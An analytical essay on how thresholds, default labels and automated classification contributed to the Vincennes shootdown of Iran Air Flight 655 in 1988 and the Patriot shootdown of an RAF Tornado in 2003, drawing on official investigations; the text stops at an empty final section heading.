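# What the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns teach about setting thresholds for automated target classification

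## How an air defense system decides what it is tracking and whether to fire

An air defense system combines radars, computers and missiles so that a crew can find flying objects and shoot down the hostile ones. Crews occasionally shoot down aircraft that pose no threat. On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes*, which carried the Aegis combat system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken the airliner, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, for an Iranian F-14 fighter.

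In late March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions and so threatens the battery. In early April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system falsely reported a tactical (short-range) ballistic missile.

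An air defense system gets from a radar echo to a launch through a series of smaller decisions, some made by software and others by people. The U.S. Army's (2020) manual on air and missile defense lists the steps as surveil, detect, track and identify, evaluate the threat and assign a weapon, engage, and assess. The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) gives far more detail on how Patriot works internally, but it has long been out of force and predates the upgrades that from 1988 on gave Patriot some ability against ballistic missiles. It is therefore useful for understanding how the designers laid out these steps, but a poor guide to the settings of 2003.

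### From echo to track

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station, a power plant and up to eight launchers. Only the control station is staffed during the air battle. The radar antenna stays fixed while electronics steer its beam across an assigned sector of sky, and software runs the search. At this stage, the system turns reflected radio energy into a detection, which shows only that something is there. Operators can shrink the sector, but the U.S. Army advised them against it because a smaller sector can delay or prevent detection.

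After the radar detects an object, software sets how often the radar should look at it again and begins a track, the running record of the object's position, speed, heading and altitude. Once the track is stable, the battery reports it over a data link to battalion headquarters, where another computer tries to match it with tracks from other batteries. If there is a match, the battery gets back whatever information the battalion already has on the object, including its identity. If there is none, the computer opens a new file. People can drop a track or ask for a recheck, but they usually let this stage run automatically.

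A track is only a record, and a radar can produce one for an object that does not exist. These false tracks were still a problem after the Iraq war. The Army began testing a version of the Patriot software in September 2016, and DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, listed mitigating false tracks among that version's aims.

### What is it, and whose is it?

The next step is identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio query that a working friendly transponder answers. Versions of the query are called modes. The radar set sends the query and receives a valid reply, a garbled reply or no reply. In the 1987 design, when a track gave a valid reply in Mode 4, a military mode, the software immediately labelled it a "true friend", even if the crew had set identification to manual or an operator had already called the track hostile. Operators could revoke that label but could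 not assign it by switch. A reply in Mode 3, which civilian aircraft also use, carried less weight. If it came from a track that the software had called hostile or unknown, an officer might have to relabel the track a friend by hand. Silence is weaker evidence than a valid reply, because it can come from an enemy or from a friend with a broken transponder.

Classification then determines what kind of object a track is, such as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, and identification determines whether it is friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. The U.S. Army's 2020 definition of classification also includes nationality, which blurs the line between the two. In Patriot, software does the classifying. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) describes how the system's computers calculate altitude, speed and trajectory, then use them to distinguish friendly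 planes from hostile ones and one type of missile from another. The crew sees the result as an icon on a screen.

The class assigned to a track changes what later evidence about it means. Nobody expects a missile to answer an IFF query or keep to a flight corridor, so once a track is labeled a missile, its failure to reply looks normal.

The 1987 identification procedure for aircraft kept a running score for each track. Before operations began, the crew or battalion headquarters entered the criteria, which included corridors of safe passage, prohibited and restricted volumes of airspace, volumes that marked a flight's origin as friendly or hostile, and a "minimum safe velocity" that counted as a friendly sign. Jamming or a sudden appearance on the radar could count as a hostile sign. The software added points when a track met a friendly criterion, subtracted points when it met a hostile one,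 and recalculated the total every few seconds. It classified a track as hostile if the total was low enough, as an assumed friend or a friend if it was high enough, and as unknown otherwise.

Nobody in the field could change the point values, which the U.S. Army kept in a classified companion manual. But a crew could switch between three complete sets of them, for peacetime, heightened alert and wartime, so the same flight could be labelled differently depending on which set was in use. Operators could also assign identities themselves, and in the manual setting every track stayed unknown until a person relabelled it or a Mode 4 reply came in. The Army preferred the automatic setting. It held that software with properly chosen criteria identified tracks faster, more reliably and more consistently than people did, and left operators free for special cases.

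### Permission to fire

Even after a track has been identified, a unit may fire on it only if the rules of engagement allow it. These orders also cover self-defense. Patriot's software applies them partly through a weapons control status, which higher headquarters directs for a battery's whole area and which can differ for particular volumes inside it. The system may automatically engage hostile and unknown tracks under "weapons free", but only hostile ones under "weapons tight". Under "weapons hold" it engages nothing automatically, although an operator can still fire on a hostile track manually. Friendly tracks are never eligible, so an operator who wants to fire on one must first change its label to hostile. If nobody selects a status, the system defaults to "weapons tight".

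Commanders can also control individual engagements. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) distinguishes positive control, in which a control center directs a battery's fire by data link or voice, from procedural control, which relies on rules set beforehand. According to the manual, central control would be tight whenever friendly air forces had the upper hand, to prevent fratricide (mistaken attacks on one's own or allied forces). But the manual also recommended "management by exception", in which controllers step in only to stop prohibited engagements. This reduces the workload, but it also means that a launch can go ahead because nobody higher up objected in time.

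The software then ranks the eligible tracks by threat and lists them, most dangerous first, at two consoles in the control station. One operator starts and monitors engagements, and the other is responsible for preventing fire on friendly aircraft.

In semi-automatic mode, the system fires at the top-ranked track only after a person authorizes it, whereas in automatic mode it fires at a qualifying track unless a person stops it. Both modes use the same radar, score and ranking. The operator can still abort a missile in flight.

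Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, recalls in *Patriot Wars* that an engineer at the prime contractor told him the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard. Safeguard was an American system of the 1970s for stopping a nuclear missile salvo at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more cluttered and a track is easier to misidentify. Hawley considered Patriot's algorithms too "brittle" for that setting, meaning that they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. He also remembers that the first guidance to units ruled out automatic mode, whereas the 1987 manual left the choice to each unit's standing procedures. Ballistic missiles strengthened the case for automatic mode because, in Hawley's account, engaging one is too complex and too quick for people to run step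 by step. Crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War.

### Where Aegis differs

Aegis performs the same tasks but divides them differently between machine and crew. Its radar has a long range, and it can track many objects at once and send the tracks automatically to other units. Large screens in the ship's combat information center show the tracks alongside other information. In 1988 the system did little more than this to help judge what an aircraft was. In his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis "was never advertised" as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that this decision remained "a matter for human judgment".

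On the *Vincennes*, people did by hand and by voice much of what Patriot does in software. One sailor sent the IFF query and had to move its range setting manually to keep up with the target. Another, whose console showed the aircraft's altitude, reported to the others over an internal voice circuit. A senior air-defense officer advised the captain based on what he heard, and the captain gave the order to fire. The label "F-14" was in the computer because a crew member had made that identification. Crowe considered even the IFF reply "only one piece in the puzzle", since an attacker could answer in a civilian mode or not answer at all.

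Crowe reported that Aegis had performed as designed and that its sensor data were accurate, so one should look for the error in 1988 among the people who read and relayed the data, and in the orders they worked under. In 2003, Patriot itself produced the wrong classification, and people became involved afterward. The difference is one of degree, because Patriot in semi-automatic mode also leaves the decision to fire to a person. In Hawley's diagram of its decision cycle, the radar detects and classifies the object, and humans then apply outside information and context. But a Patriot operator starts from the software's classification, while the crew of the *Vincennes* had to classify the aircraft themselves from an altitude, a speed and an IFF code.

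### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

Several steps in the process depend on a threshold, the amount of evidence required to assign a label or launch a missile. A threshold can lead to two kinds of error. A false engagement is a shot at a friendly or civilian aircraft, or at nothing, because a person or machine got the classification or identification wrong. A missed engagement is a failure to fire at a real threat.

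An invented example shows how the two hang together. Suppose that software scores ten tracks from 0 to 10 for how much they resemble missiles. Five of them are missiles and score 9, 8, 8, 6 and 5. The other five are aircraft and score 6, 4, 3, 2 and 2. If the battery fires at 7 and above, it spares every aircraft but lets two missiles through. If it fires at 5 and above, it engages all five missiles and one aircraft. No setting avoids both errors, because one of the aircraft scores higher than one of the missiles. Moving the threshold exchanges one error for the other, and only better evidence reduces both. If an IFF reply took three points off that aircraft, the battery could fire at 5 and above and get all ten right. (How many aircraft such an error rate would cost in a real campaign depends also on how many fly past.)

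The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. Safeguard was designed to stop nuclear warheads, so a miss would have been catastrophic, and tolerance for risk was, as Hawley puts it, very high. A recent miss also tends to lower the threshold. After an Iraqi missile attack on the American frigate *Stark* in 1987, US commanders in the Persian Gulf received revised rules of engagement. Crowe summarized the rules as meaning that commanders did not have to be shot at before responding.

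Patriot's point totals set a threshold in software, where an engineer can find and test it, but an order can also set one. Changing from "weapons tight" to "weapons free" leaves every point value the same, but under "tight" the system fires automatically only if a track shows enough hostile signs, while under "free" it fires unless the track shows enough friendly signs. A default label has much the same effect. In 1988 the internal directives of the American task force in the Gulf called for labeling all tracks that originated in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, noted this in his endorsement and undertook to have the directives corrected.

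A threshold set by a crew's habits is harder to find because nobody has written it down. Semi-automatic mode requires a human decision, but an operator who approves whatever is at the top of the list is just applying the software's threshold. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, concluded that Patriot's operating protocol in 2003 was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software, according to MIT Technology Review.

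## The Vincennes in 1988: an unidentified aircraft labelled hostile by default

The *Vincennes* had a written threshold for classifying aircraft. On 14 May 1988, six days before the cruiser joined the American task force in the Persian Gulf, a task-group commander sent out a message on air warfare that included an order to label tracks from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". On 3 July, an operator on the *Vincennes* correctly followed that order by giving the label to Iran Air Flight 655 as it crossed the Iranian coast, in the same minute that the ship's radar first detected it.

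Rear Admiral William Fogarty held hearings on the shootdown in Bahrain that July, and General Crist and Admiral Crowe then endorsed his report with comments. The U.S. Department of Defense has released versions of the report with different passages blacked out, and the labelling order appears in the fuller one. The ship's magnetic tapes recorded the radar data and most of the crew's button presses, second by second, so Fogarty could compare them with what the crew remembered. But the tapes did not record what Captain Will Rogers and his two senior officers did at their own consoles.

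### From takeoff to impact

The *Vincennes* was already fighting when the airliner took off. Iranian gunboats had fired on its helicopter at about 06:15 (all times GMT), and at 06:43 the cruiser and the frigate *Elmer Montgomery* opened fire on two groups of boats. During the next eleven minutes, a round jammed in one of the cruiser's guns. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep its other gun pointed at the boats, and the turn threw books and loose equipment to the floor of the combat information center. Rogers kept his own display on the boats.

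At 06:47 the radar picked up an aircraft 47 nautical miles away at 900 feet, above the runway at Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian flights shared with the Iranian air force. It was Iran Air Flight 655, 27 minutes behind its scheduled departure time of 06:20. The sailor supervising identification checked the airline schedule when the track appeared. From takeoff until the missiles hit, the airliner's transponder answered in Mode 3 with the code 6760, which the control tower had assigned. The ship's tapes and a technical report that Iran sent to the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, both show this.

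The first radio warning went out at 06:49, when the aircraft was 40 miles off at 4,000 feet. At about 06:50 the identification supervisor saw a reply in Mode 2, a military mode, with the code 1100, which American intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. He announced an F-14, and another crew member labelled the track as one on the ship's large screens. A minute later Rogers's adviser on air defense told the task force commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, that an Iranian F-14 was closing and that the ship meant to fire at 20 miles unless it turned away. Less agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. At about the same time an officer who had watched the altitude rise jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to show he had heard.

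The aircraft reached 20 miles at 06:52, climbing through about 10,000 feet, and Rogers held his fire. His crew had detected no radar emissions typical of a fighter. At 06:53 the frigate *Sides*, which Rogers also commanded by then, broadcast the last warning on the civilian distress frequency. Soon after, the tactical information coordinator, a sailor who passed track data to the officers over an internal voice circuit, began to report that the aircraft was losing altitude. The airliner was in fact climbing throughout, toward its assigned altitude of 14,000 feet. Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05. The first missile left the ship 17 seconds later and hit the airliner at 06:54:43, 8 miles away at 13,500 feet.

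### The order behind the label

The rules of engagement for American ships in the Gulf required a crew to positively identify an aircraft before declaring it hostile and engaging it. The only exception was for an aircraft that committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. Flight 655 had committed no hostile act, so the case for firing rested on intent, which the crew had to judge while under orders to presume the aircraft was an enemy.

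Other standing orders made the presumption hard to rebut. A September 1986 supplement to the rules warned that a suicide attack was the most serious threat and would probably come from a craft that seemed to be operating normally until it attacked. Fogarty similarly wrote that a commander could not disregard an aircraft just because it answered in Mode 3 and flew along a commercial airway. Crowe added that an attacker would probably prefer to be in an airway if that confused his target, and that airways covered more than half of the Gulf anyway. Each of these points is sound, but together they mean that an airliner could behave normally in every way and still be labelled hostile.

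The pilot could still have avoided being treated as hostile by answering the radio or turning away. Fogarty thought a ship would probably not see an aircraft above 25,000 feet as a threat, but a flight bound for Dubai at 14,000 feet was not going to climb that high. No friendly fighter was close enough to go and look. The ship could not easily ask air traffic control either, because American ships in the Gulf had only one radio for the civilian band. They kept it on the distress frequency, and changing its preset frequencies could take an hour.

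The task force's directives did include criteria for identifying an aircraft as commercial. Crist ordered these criteria corrected along with the default label, but the part of his sentence that would have described them is redacted in the fuller release. The public record therefore doesn't show whether Flight 655 met them.

The memory of the *Stark* contributed much to the readiness to fire. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, Dotterway's (1992) master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, recounts that the frigate was on patrol on the evening of 17 May 1987 when an American surveillance plane told it about an Iraqi F-1 jet. The jet then hit the ship with missiles, in what Fogarty's investigators called an erroneous attack. The revised rules that followed were meant to prevent another missed engagement, and Fogarty listed the *Stark* among the grounds for Rogers's decision.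 But the warning about normal-looking attackers predated the *Stark* attack, and the labelling message came in the month after a battle on 18 April 1988, in which American forces sank or badly damaged three Iranian vessels and Iranian F-4s took off from Bandar Abbas.

The task force had less experience of the harm that could come from the opposite error, treating a civilian aircraft as hostile. On 8 June 1988 the American frigate *Halyburton* challenged a British Airways flight that was landing at Dubai. The pilot turned as directed and nearly collided with another airliner, and the American embassy sent a letter of apology. Between 2 June and 2 July the force counted 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military planes and 2 to commercial ones.

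The Aegis software labelled an unidentified aircraft an assumed enemy if it was above 55,000 feet and flying at between 1,150 and 2,200 knots. Flight 655 never got above 13,500 feet or much past 385 knots, so the software would not have given it that label. Tests of the software's threshold would have found nothing wrong with how it treated airliners. People applied the label to Flight 655 by hand because of a message, and their only criterion was that the aircraft had departed from Iran.

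Crowe unintentionally made the best case for the importance of the default label when he defended Captain Rogers. He argued that the mistaken F-14 identification was not critical, because without it the contact would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile" and the crew would probably have acted no differently. He wrote that Rogers could suspect a link between the aircraft and the gunboats "until proved otherwise. The proof never came." If Crowe was right, the default label was almost enough by itself to lead the crew to fire, and an Iranian airliner that flew toward an American warship during a gunfight and did not answer its radio was in mortal danger whether or not anyone misread an IFF code.

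Crowe's claim is hard to reconcile with Fogarty's view that Rogers might not have engaged if he had relied solely on the ship's command and decision computers. The computers showed a climbing aircraft with a Mode 3 reply, under the same default label. Less's agreement to the engagement also depended partly on the report of an F-14. Crowe's claim is therefore too strong. The label made it permissible to fire on weak evidence, and the false reports then made that evidence seem stronger than it was.

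### The same evidence on another ship

The *Sides*, about 18 miles from the *Vincennes*, was tracking the same aircraft. Two men in its combat information center read the Mode 3 code and took the aircraft for a regular Iranian passenger flight to the Emirates. They remembered telling their tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. The captain of the *Sides* decided that the aircraft was no threat because it would not pass close to his ship, F-14s had little ability to attack ships, his ship had detected no radar emissions from it, and earlier flights had been harmless. He noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane in the west. Fogarty's timeline does not record anyone on the *Sides* passing this judgment to the *Vincennes*.

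So the order did not force every crew to the same conclusion. The comparison is imperfect because the *Sides* was not shooting at gunboats and the aircraft was not flying toward it. Still, it shows how much a crew's interpretation of the evidence depended on its starting assumptions. The table compares the reasons Rogers and his adviser gave for thinking the aircraft hostile with what Fogarty's investigators established.

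| Ground for suspicion | What the investigators established |
|---|---|
| It came from a military airfield | Civilian flights used the field too, and ten were on the schedule for that day |
| It was heading straight for the ship | The ship had moved to within about a mile of the centerline of the airliner's airway |
| It did not answer warnings | The pilot was probably not listening to the civilian distress frequency |
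| It was off the centerline of the airway | It was about 3.4 miles off, in a corridor 20 miles wide |
| It was lower than earlier airliners | It was still climbing |
| It gave off no detectable radar signal | F-14s can fly with their radar off, but the Airbus's weather radar was also hard to detect from that angle |
| It was speeding up | It went from 232 to 371 knots in five minutes of climbing, then stayed between 371 and 385 |
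| It replied in Mode 2 with an F-14's code | The tapes hold no such reply from this track, and Airbus had never delivered an airliner with Mode 2 |
| It was descending | It climbed until the missiles hit |

Only the Mode 2 reply and the descent were false. The other evidence was at least partly true, but it fit an airliner leaving Bandar Abbas about as well as it fit a fighter, so it should have changed the crew's assessment little. If an airliner on that route was as likely as an F-14 to fly toward the ship, for example, the heading gave the crew no reason to be more or less sure of its initial label, "assumed enemy". The crew instead counted each item as another sign of hostility.

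The ships broadcast nine warnings, five on the military distress frequency and four on the civilian one. The task force's briefing for newly arrived ships had advised that neither Iranians nor commercial aircraft would answer on the military frequency, so silence there was almost no evidence of hostile intent. On that frequency the *Vincennes* first addressed an "unidentified Iranian aircraft", then an "Iranian fighter", and at 20 miles an "Iranian F-14". An airline pilot who heard those calls would have had good reason to think they were meant for another aircraft. The civilian broadcasts were addressed to an unknown or unidentified aircraft and gave its course, speed and position or bearing. Fogarty judged the standard wording ambiguous because pilots could not tell which of them the ship meant. He also thought the pilot of Flight 655 was too busy with his climb and with two air traffic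 control centers to monitor the civilian distress frequency. Crowe called the failure to monitor it "significantly negligent".

### A reply from the wrong aircraft

The *Vincennes* collected IFF replies in two ways. Aegis automatically queried each track once a minute and attached every reply to the track it came from. Throughout the flight, this channel recorded only Mode 3, code 6760, for the airliner. The second channel, a separate device called the remote control indicator, displayed any replies from a distance the operator had chosen. He had to keep adjusting this distance, called the range gate, by hand.

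According to Fogarty's reconstruction, the identification supervisor selected the airliner's track as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner flew on toward the ship, but the range gate stayed over the airfield. If a military aircraft parked there answered the query, its code would have appeared on the supervisor's indicator while he thought he was querying the airliner. A transponder on the ground that far away would normally be out of reach, but that morning a layer of air about 485 feet deep over the sea carried radio signals much farther than usual, an effect called ducting.

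This account is plausible, though nobody ever established which aircraft sent the reply. Fogarty thought it could have been a C-130 transport, an F-4 or an F-14. He also raised the possibility of a mix-up with an Iranian C-130 that took off at almost the same time as the ship fired its missiles. That aircraft was answering in Mode 1 with code 11, which looks a little like Mode 2 and code 1100. Two other crew members said they had also seen code 1100. Several believed the ship's signals intelligence room had reported F-14s, but the sailor on duty there denied this.

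Once the supervisor had spoken, the reply no longer needed to recur. Crist observed that the Mode 2 signal came once, early on, and never again, while the ship's radar system kept showing Mode 3. In his view the announcement, together with the entry "F-14" in the system, amounted to a "positive, authoritative identification" in the eyes of the crew. The automatic channel went on collecting contrary evidence every minute, and it had no means of withdrawing the tag. The identification supervisor, who could have removed it, was one of the people who believed it. (What an absent or unexpected IFF reply can prove about a target is a more general problem, and Patriot crews met it too.)

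### How a climbing aircraft came to be reported as descending

Fogarty considered altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft was not hostile, and the ship measured it accurately. Several consoles displayed it, including the one in front of Rogers's air-defense adviser. The large screens that Rogers and his senior officers watched showed a track's course, speed and position, and any tag of up to 24 characters that the crew typed in, but could not display live altitude. Rogers could therefore see the mistaken "F-14" tag at a glance, but someone had to tell him the altitude or he had to read it from a small readout that he did not normally use. He told Fogarty that his operators were better trained than he was to read it.

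The captain heard his crew over an internal channel reserved for him and the officers who coordinated the ship's weapons. Many other stations had joined it, and the load degraded the channel so much that the crew had to switch back and forth between it and a second one. The tactical information coordinator, who was shouting toward the end, testified that he used "every open spot" to keep the officers from forgetting the approaching aircraft while they dealt with the boats.

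Rogers received correct ranges and altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. After that the coordinator reported a fall in altitude, which Crist put at 1,000 feet per mile. Rogers's adviser passed the report on without checking his own console, and later explained that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he had found reliable. The ship had lost a second check when it reorganized its watch. Rogers had moved his best air-defense officer into the advisory seat, where he also had to handle radio calls with headquarters, and an inexperienced officer had taken over as air-defense coordinator. That officer had trouble even with the firing sequence. The tapes show that another operator pressed the button to request a guidance radar 23 times without success, because the officer had not completed the authorization. The software would not release a missile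 until the crew had pressed the right buttons in the right order, but it did not check whether the target was an F-14.

Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the gap between the tapes and the testimony. They proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is certain of what is happening may unconsciously reject facts that do not fit and perceive ones that do. The coordinator had no doubt that an F-14 was approaching and ignoring warnings. According to the theory, he saw it descend because he expected an attacking fighter to do so. Crist found this the most reasonable explanation. However, the two specialists reached Bahrain only after the hearings had closed, and a theory of unconscious distortion is difficult to refute.

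Fogarty also suggested a simpler explanation, that the coordinator may have read out only the range and his listeners may have taken it for altitude, or that he may have confused the two numbers on his own display. Crist's figure of 1,000 feet per mile fits this well, because anyone who heard a shrinking number of miles as thousands of feet would get that rate of descent. It does not explain everything, since other crew members also remembered a descent, though some of those memories probably formed later. One air controller recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, which Fogarty traced to 33 seconds after the missiles hit, when the wreck was falling through that height.

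Whichever explanation is right, the coordinator needed to have a scenario in mind before he could interpret the data to fit it. Because of the order, the crew treated the aircraft as hostile, and because of the stray IFF reply, they identified it as an F-14. If the officers had started from "unknown", they might have had more reason to question which of the two conflicting altitudes was correct.

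### Did the report of a descent settle it?

Crist and Crowe disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crist thought the last report, of an aircraft dropping rapidly toward the ship, "may have been pivotal" and ranked it as the most important thing Rogers had heard by then. Crowe called the misreading the most puzzling mistake of the affair but doubted that it was decisive. Only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire. An aircraft climbing at 13,000 feet could still have attacked from 9 miles away, and Rogers testified that altitude was one piece of information among many.

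Rogers's behavior at 20 miles gives Crist's view some support. By then the aircraft had been labelled hostile by default and identified as an F-14, it was closing without answering warnings, and Rogers had permission to fire, but he waited. He changed his mind between 20 miles and 10, when two things happened at once. Reports of a descent began, and the aircraft was reaching the distance at which Rogers believed his missiles became less effective. It was already inside the 13-mile range of the Maverick missiles he feared it might carry. A single incident is not enough to separate the effects of the reports and the range. An accurate report of a climb would not have given him more distance, but it would have contradicted the idea of an attack when he had to choose.

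Rogers had little time to decide. Fogarty estimated that 3 minutes and 40 seconds passed between Rogers first becoming aware of the aircraft as a possible threat and his decision, and Crist thought the choice itself took less than a minute. The default label matters most when time is this short, because a crew that runs out of time acts on what it already presumes.

### The second aircraft

Rogers came to believe in a different explanation, which involved another aircraft and a reused track number. The tapes record the facts behind it. The *Vincennes* first numbered the airliner 4474. The *Sides* reported the same aircraft over the shared data link as 4131, the computers recognized the match, and at 06:48 the *Vincennes* switched to 4131. Three minutes later the British warship *Manchester* joined the link and transmitted 4474 as the number for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of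 Oman, more than 100 miles to the southeast. Anyone on the *Vincennes* who then called up 4474 to check the airliner would have read the strike aircraft's speed and altitude.

Dotterway interviewed Rogers and analyzed the unclassified investigation report and the transcripts of a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing. She plotted the altitudes, ranges, times and speeds that crew members remembered against those in the system, and ran correlations and regressions on them. She concluded that the analysis supported Rogers on the track number and on the presence of another aircraft, and that stress played a smaller part than Fogarty believed. In her account, the main cause was the crew's failure to tell two aircraft apart. The ship lacked what systems theorists call negative feedback, information that returns to the decision-maker and corrects an error before it grows.

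Fogarty had rejected the related idea that two tracks crossed over, because he found that the link never carried two aircraft under the number 4131. This only partly answers Rogers's point, since the number given to two aircraft in succession was 4474. The tapes show that one operator called up 4474 at 06:52, for five seconds, and saw an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. Some of the crew later remembered the airliner at 445 or 450 knots, well above its true speed, and the ship's own report after the shootdown gave 445. The similarity suggests that these figures may have come from the other aircraft.

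Dotterway's second aircraft is less help in explaining the altitude reports. Counting from the start of the minute, the reports of a descent reached Rogers more than a minute after that operator's five-second look had begun, and the system had dropped track 4474 by then. The coordinator who made the reports recalled that the number had changed while the aircraft was still more than 30 miles away, so he at least knew about the switch. The tapes lack the keystrokes from the consoles of Rogers and his senior officers, so nobody can rule out a mistake there. Dotterway's statistics also rest on the crew's memories, and Fogarty had shown that some of these were wrong about when an altitude appeared on the screen. Her argument about feedback holds up better, and it does not depend on a second aircraft. The officer who called out "possible COMAIR" was giving Rogers a correction, but nobody had a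 duty to do more than acknowledge it.

### What the admirals wanted changed

Fogarty concluded that no American had been negligent and recommended leaving the rules of engagement unchanged. Crist still sent the air-defense adviser a letter of censure for failing to make sure that his information was accurate. The other version released by the U.S. Department of Defense shows that Crowe opposed the letter, and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had it withdrawn. Crowe held Iran principally responsible for starting the gunfight and letting an airliner fly into it. The findings also record, without giving a time, that the *Vincennes* entered Iranian territorial waters during the fight with the boats, although it had said in its warnings on the military frequency that it was in international waters.

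Most of the technical recommendations addressed the failure to get correct data to the captain. Fogarty asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and to find a way to make the IFF range gate follow the selected track. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and to separate vital information from the rest so that a captain would not have to look back and forth between displays. He also wanted ships that operated near airliners to formalize "target designation", the process of assigning an identity to a track. He wrote that a senior officer should confirm or reject any important report, especially one that arrives just as the captain is about to fire.

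Fogarty proposed studying the effects of stress on crews in ships like the *Vincennes*, including whether the Navy could draw up a psychological profile for people in such posts. Crist suggested building measures of human performance into battle simulations to find out how overload affects a crew's judgment. Both proposals would be useful, but they address how a crew handles evidence, not how much evidence its orders require.

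Fogarty's training proposals dealt more directly with the threshold. In an exercise off the Philippines in May 1988, the *Vincennes* had practiced picking out attackers from other air traffic, but its crew had relied mainly on Mode 4, which only friendly military aircraft answer. Mode 4 cannot distinguish an Iranian fighter from an Iranian airliner. Fogarty wanted the Navy to develop a common identification matrix for crowded airspace. He also wanted some of the target drones in live missile exercises to fly commercial flight profiles, with civilian IFF codes, close to simulated enemies, which would test whether crews could avoid shooting at airliners as well as stop attackers.

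He also wanted airliners to climb to at least 25,000 feet over land before they crossed the Gulf, which would have kept civilian traffic away from the threshold without changing the threshold itself. Only Crist's instruction to correct the guidance dealt directly with the default label, and the released text of his endorsement does not give the new wording.

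## The Tornado in March 2003: missile criteria that a landing aircraft could meet

In March 2003 Patriot's software labelled a British Tornado an anti-radiation missile because the aircraft's flight path fit the criteria for that class. The battery's crew accepted the label and fired in self-defense. In 1988, by contrast, the Vincennes crew had labelled an airliner an assumed enemy themselves, because an order required it.

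The main public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a six-page summary of the findings of a Royal Air Force Board of Inquiry. The Board had the Tornado's data recorder and wreckage, along with statements from British and American witnesses, and it shared information with parallel US Army investigations.

### About a minute to decide

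Tornado ZG710 was the second of two aircraft flying back from Iraq to Ali Al Salem, an air base in Kuwait. Its crew had completed their checks on returning to Kuwaiti airspace, and the pilot had just begun to descend. At 02:48 local time on 23 March (23:48 GMT on 22 March), a Patriot missile hit the aircraft at 17,938 feet. The missile instantly killed the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams, both named in the Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* (2003). The lead aircraft returned safely (Shukla, *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, 2026).

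The battery had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that it had successfully engaged one the day before and that its crew was monitoring up to 50 tracks. The Tornado appeared on the display as an anti-radiation missile coming directly at the battery. The crew sent an IFF query, got no reply, and launched. FlightGlobal put the range at 25 km.

Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide whether to engage. The Ministry of Defence put it at about one minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's human-factors work on the system, gives less than 10 seconds, but in a sentence about decisions against ballistic missiles, and the software had not classified the Tornado as one. The Cove, an Australian Army website, counts three minutes from the classification to the destruction of the aircraft, which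 includes the missile's flight. The Ministry's figure is the safest to use because its Board had the best access to evidence.

### How a descent fit the missile class

Patriot's computer recognizes hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The numerical limits are not public, but the Ministry of Defence said the criteria were based on the many different anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. These missiles do not all fly alike, so criteria covering all of them had to be very broad. ZG710 met the criteria as it began its descent toward the base.

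Both an anti-radiation missile homing in on a radar and an aircraft landing near that radar descend as they approach it. Accounts of the battery's position differ. Shukla says it was guarding the air base, while *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), a master's thesis at MIT, puts it near Camp Doha, protecting troops. The Board's published findings give no location, but they state that the Tornado might have flown a different route if the people who wrote the approach procedures had considered where the Patriot batteries were and where their missiles could reach.

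McCarthy describes the approach as a combat landing, in which the pilot stays high until late and then dives toward the runway. The Board found only that the pilot had followed the published speeds and heights. If a routine approach met the criteria, other coalition jets using the same procedure were also at risk. A senior RAF source told FlightGlobal that Patriot's targeting was "so generic that many coalition aircraft could meet its engagement criteria". That is one anonymous opinion, but it fits poorly with the British ministry's phrase "unique circumstances", quoted in Flight International (2004).

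The missing IFF reply counted toward the missile class. It also removed the one piece of evidence that would have ruled that class out, so the decision rested on the flight profile. The Board concluded that a valid Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement.

The chance that the software classifies a friendly aircraft on that approach as a missile is the chance that no valid reply arrives, multiplied by the chance that the aircraft's flight profile fits the criteria given that it has not replied. Tight criteria keep the second probability small, so an aircraft with a failed transponder usually isn't classified as a missile. If nearly every normal approach fits the criteria, the second probability is close to one, and the software will misclassify almost every friendly aircraft whose reply fails.

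The lead Tornado landed, and according to The Cove, its IFF was working. If both aircraft flew the same published approach, only the IFF reply distinguished the lead aircraft from the one the battery shot down, and the flight-profile criteria protected neither. This comparison is only suggestive, because the Board did not state in its published findings whether the battery also tracked the lead aircraft.

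### Broad criteria or local ones

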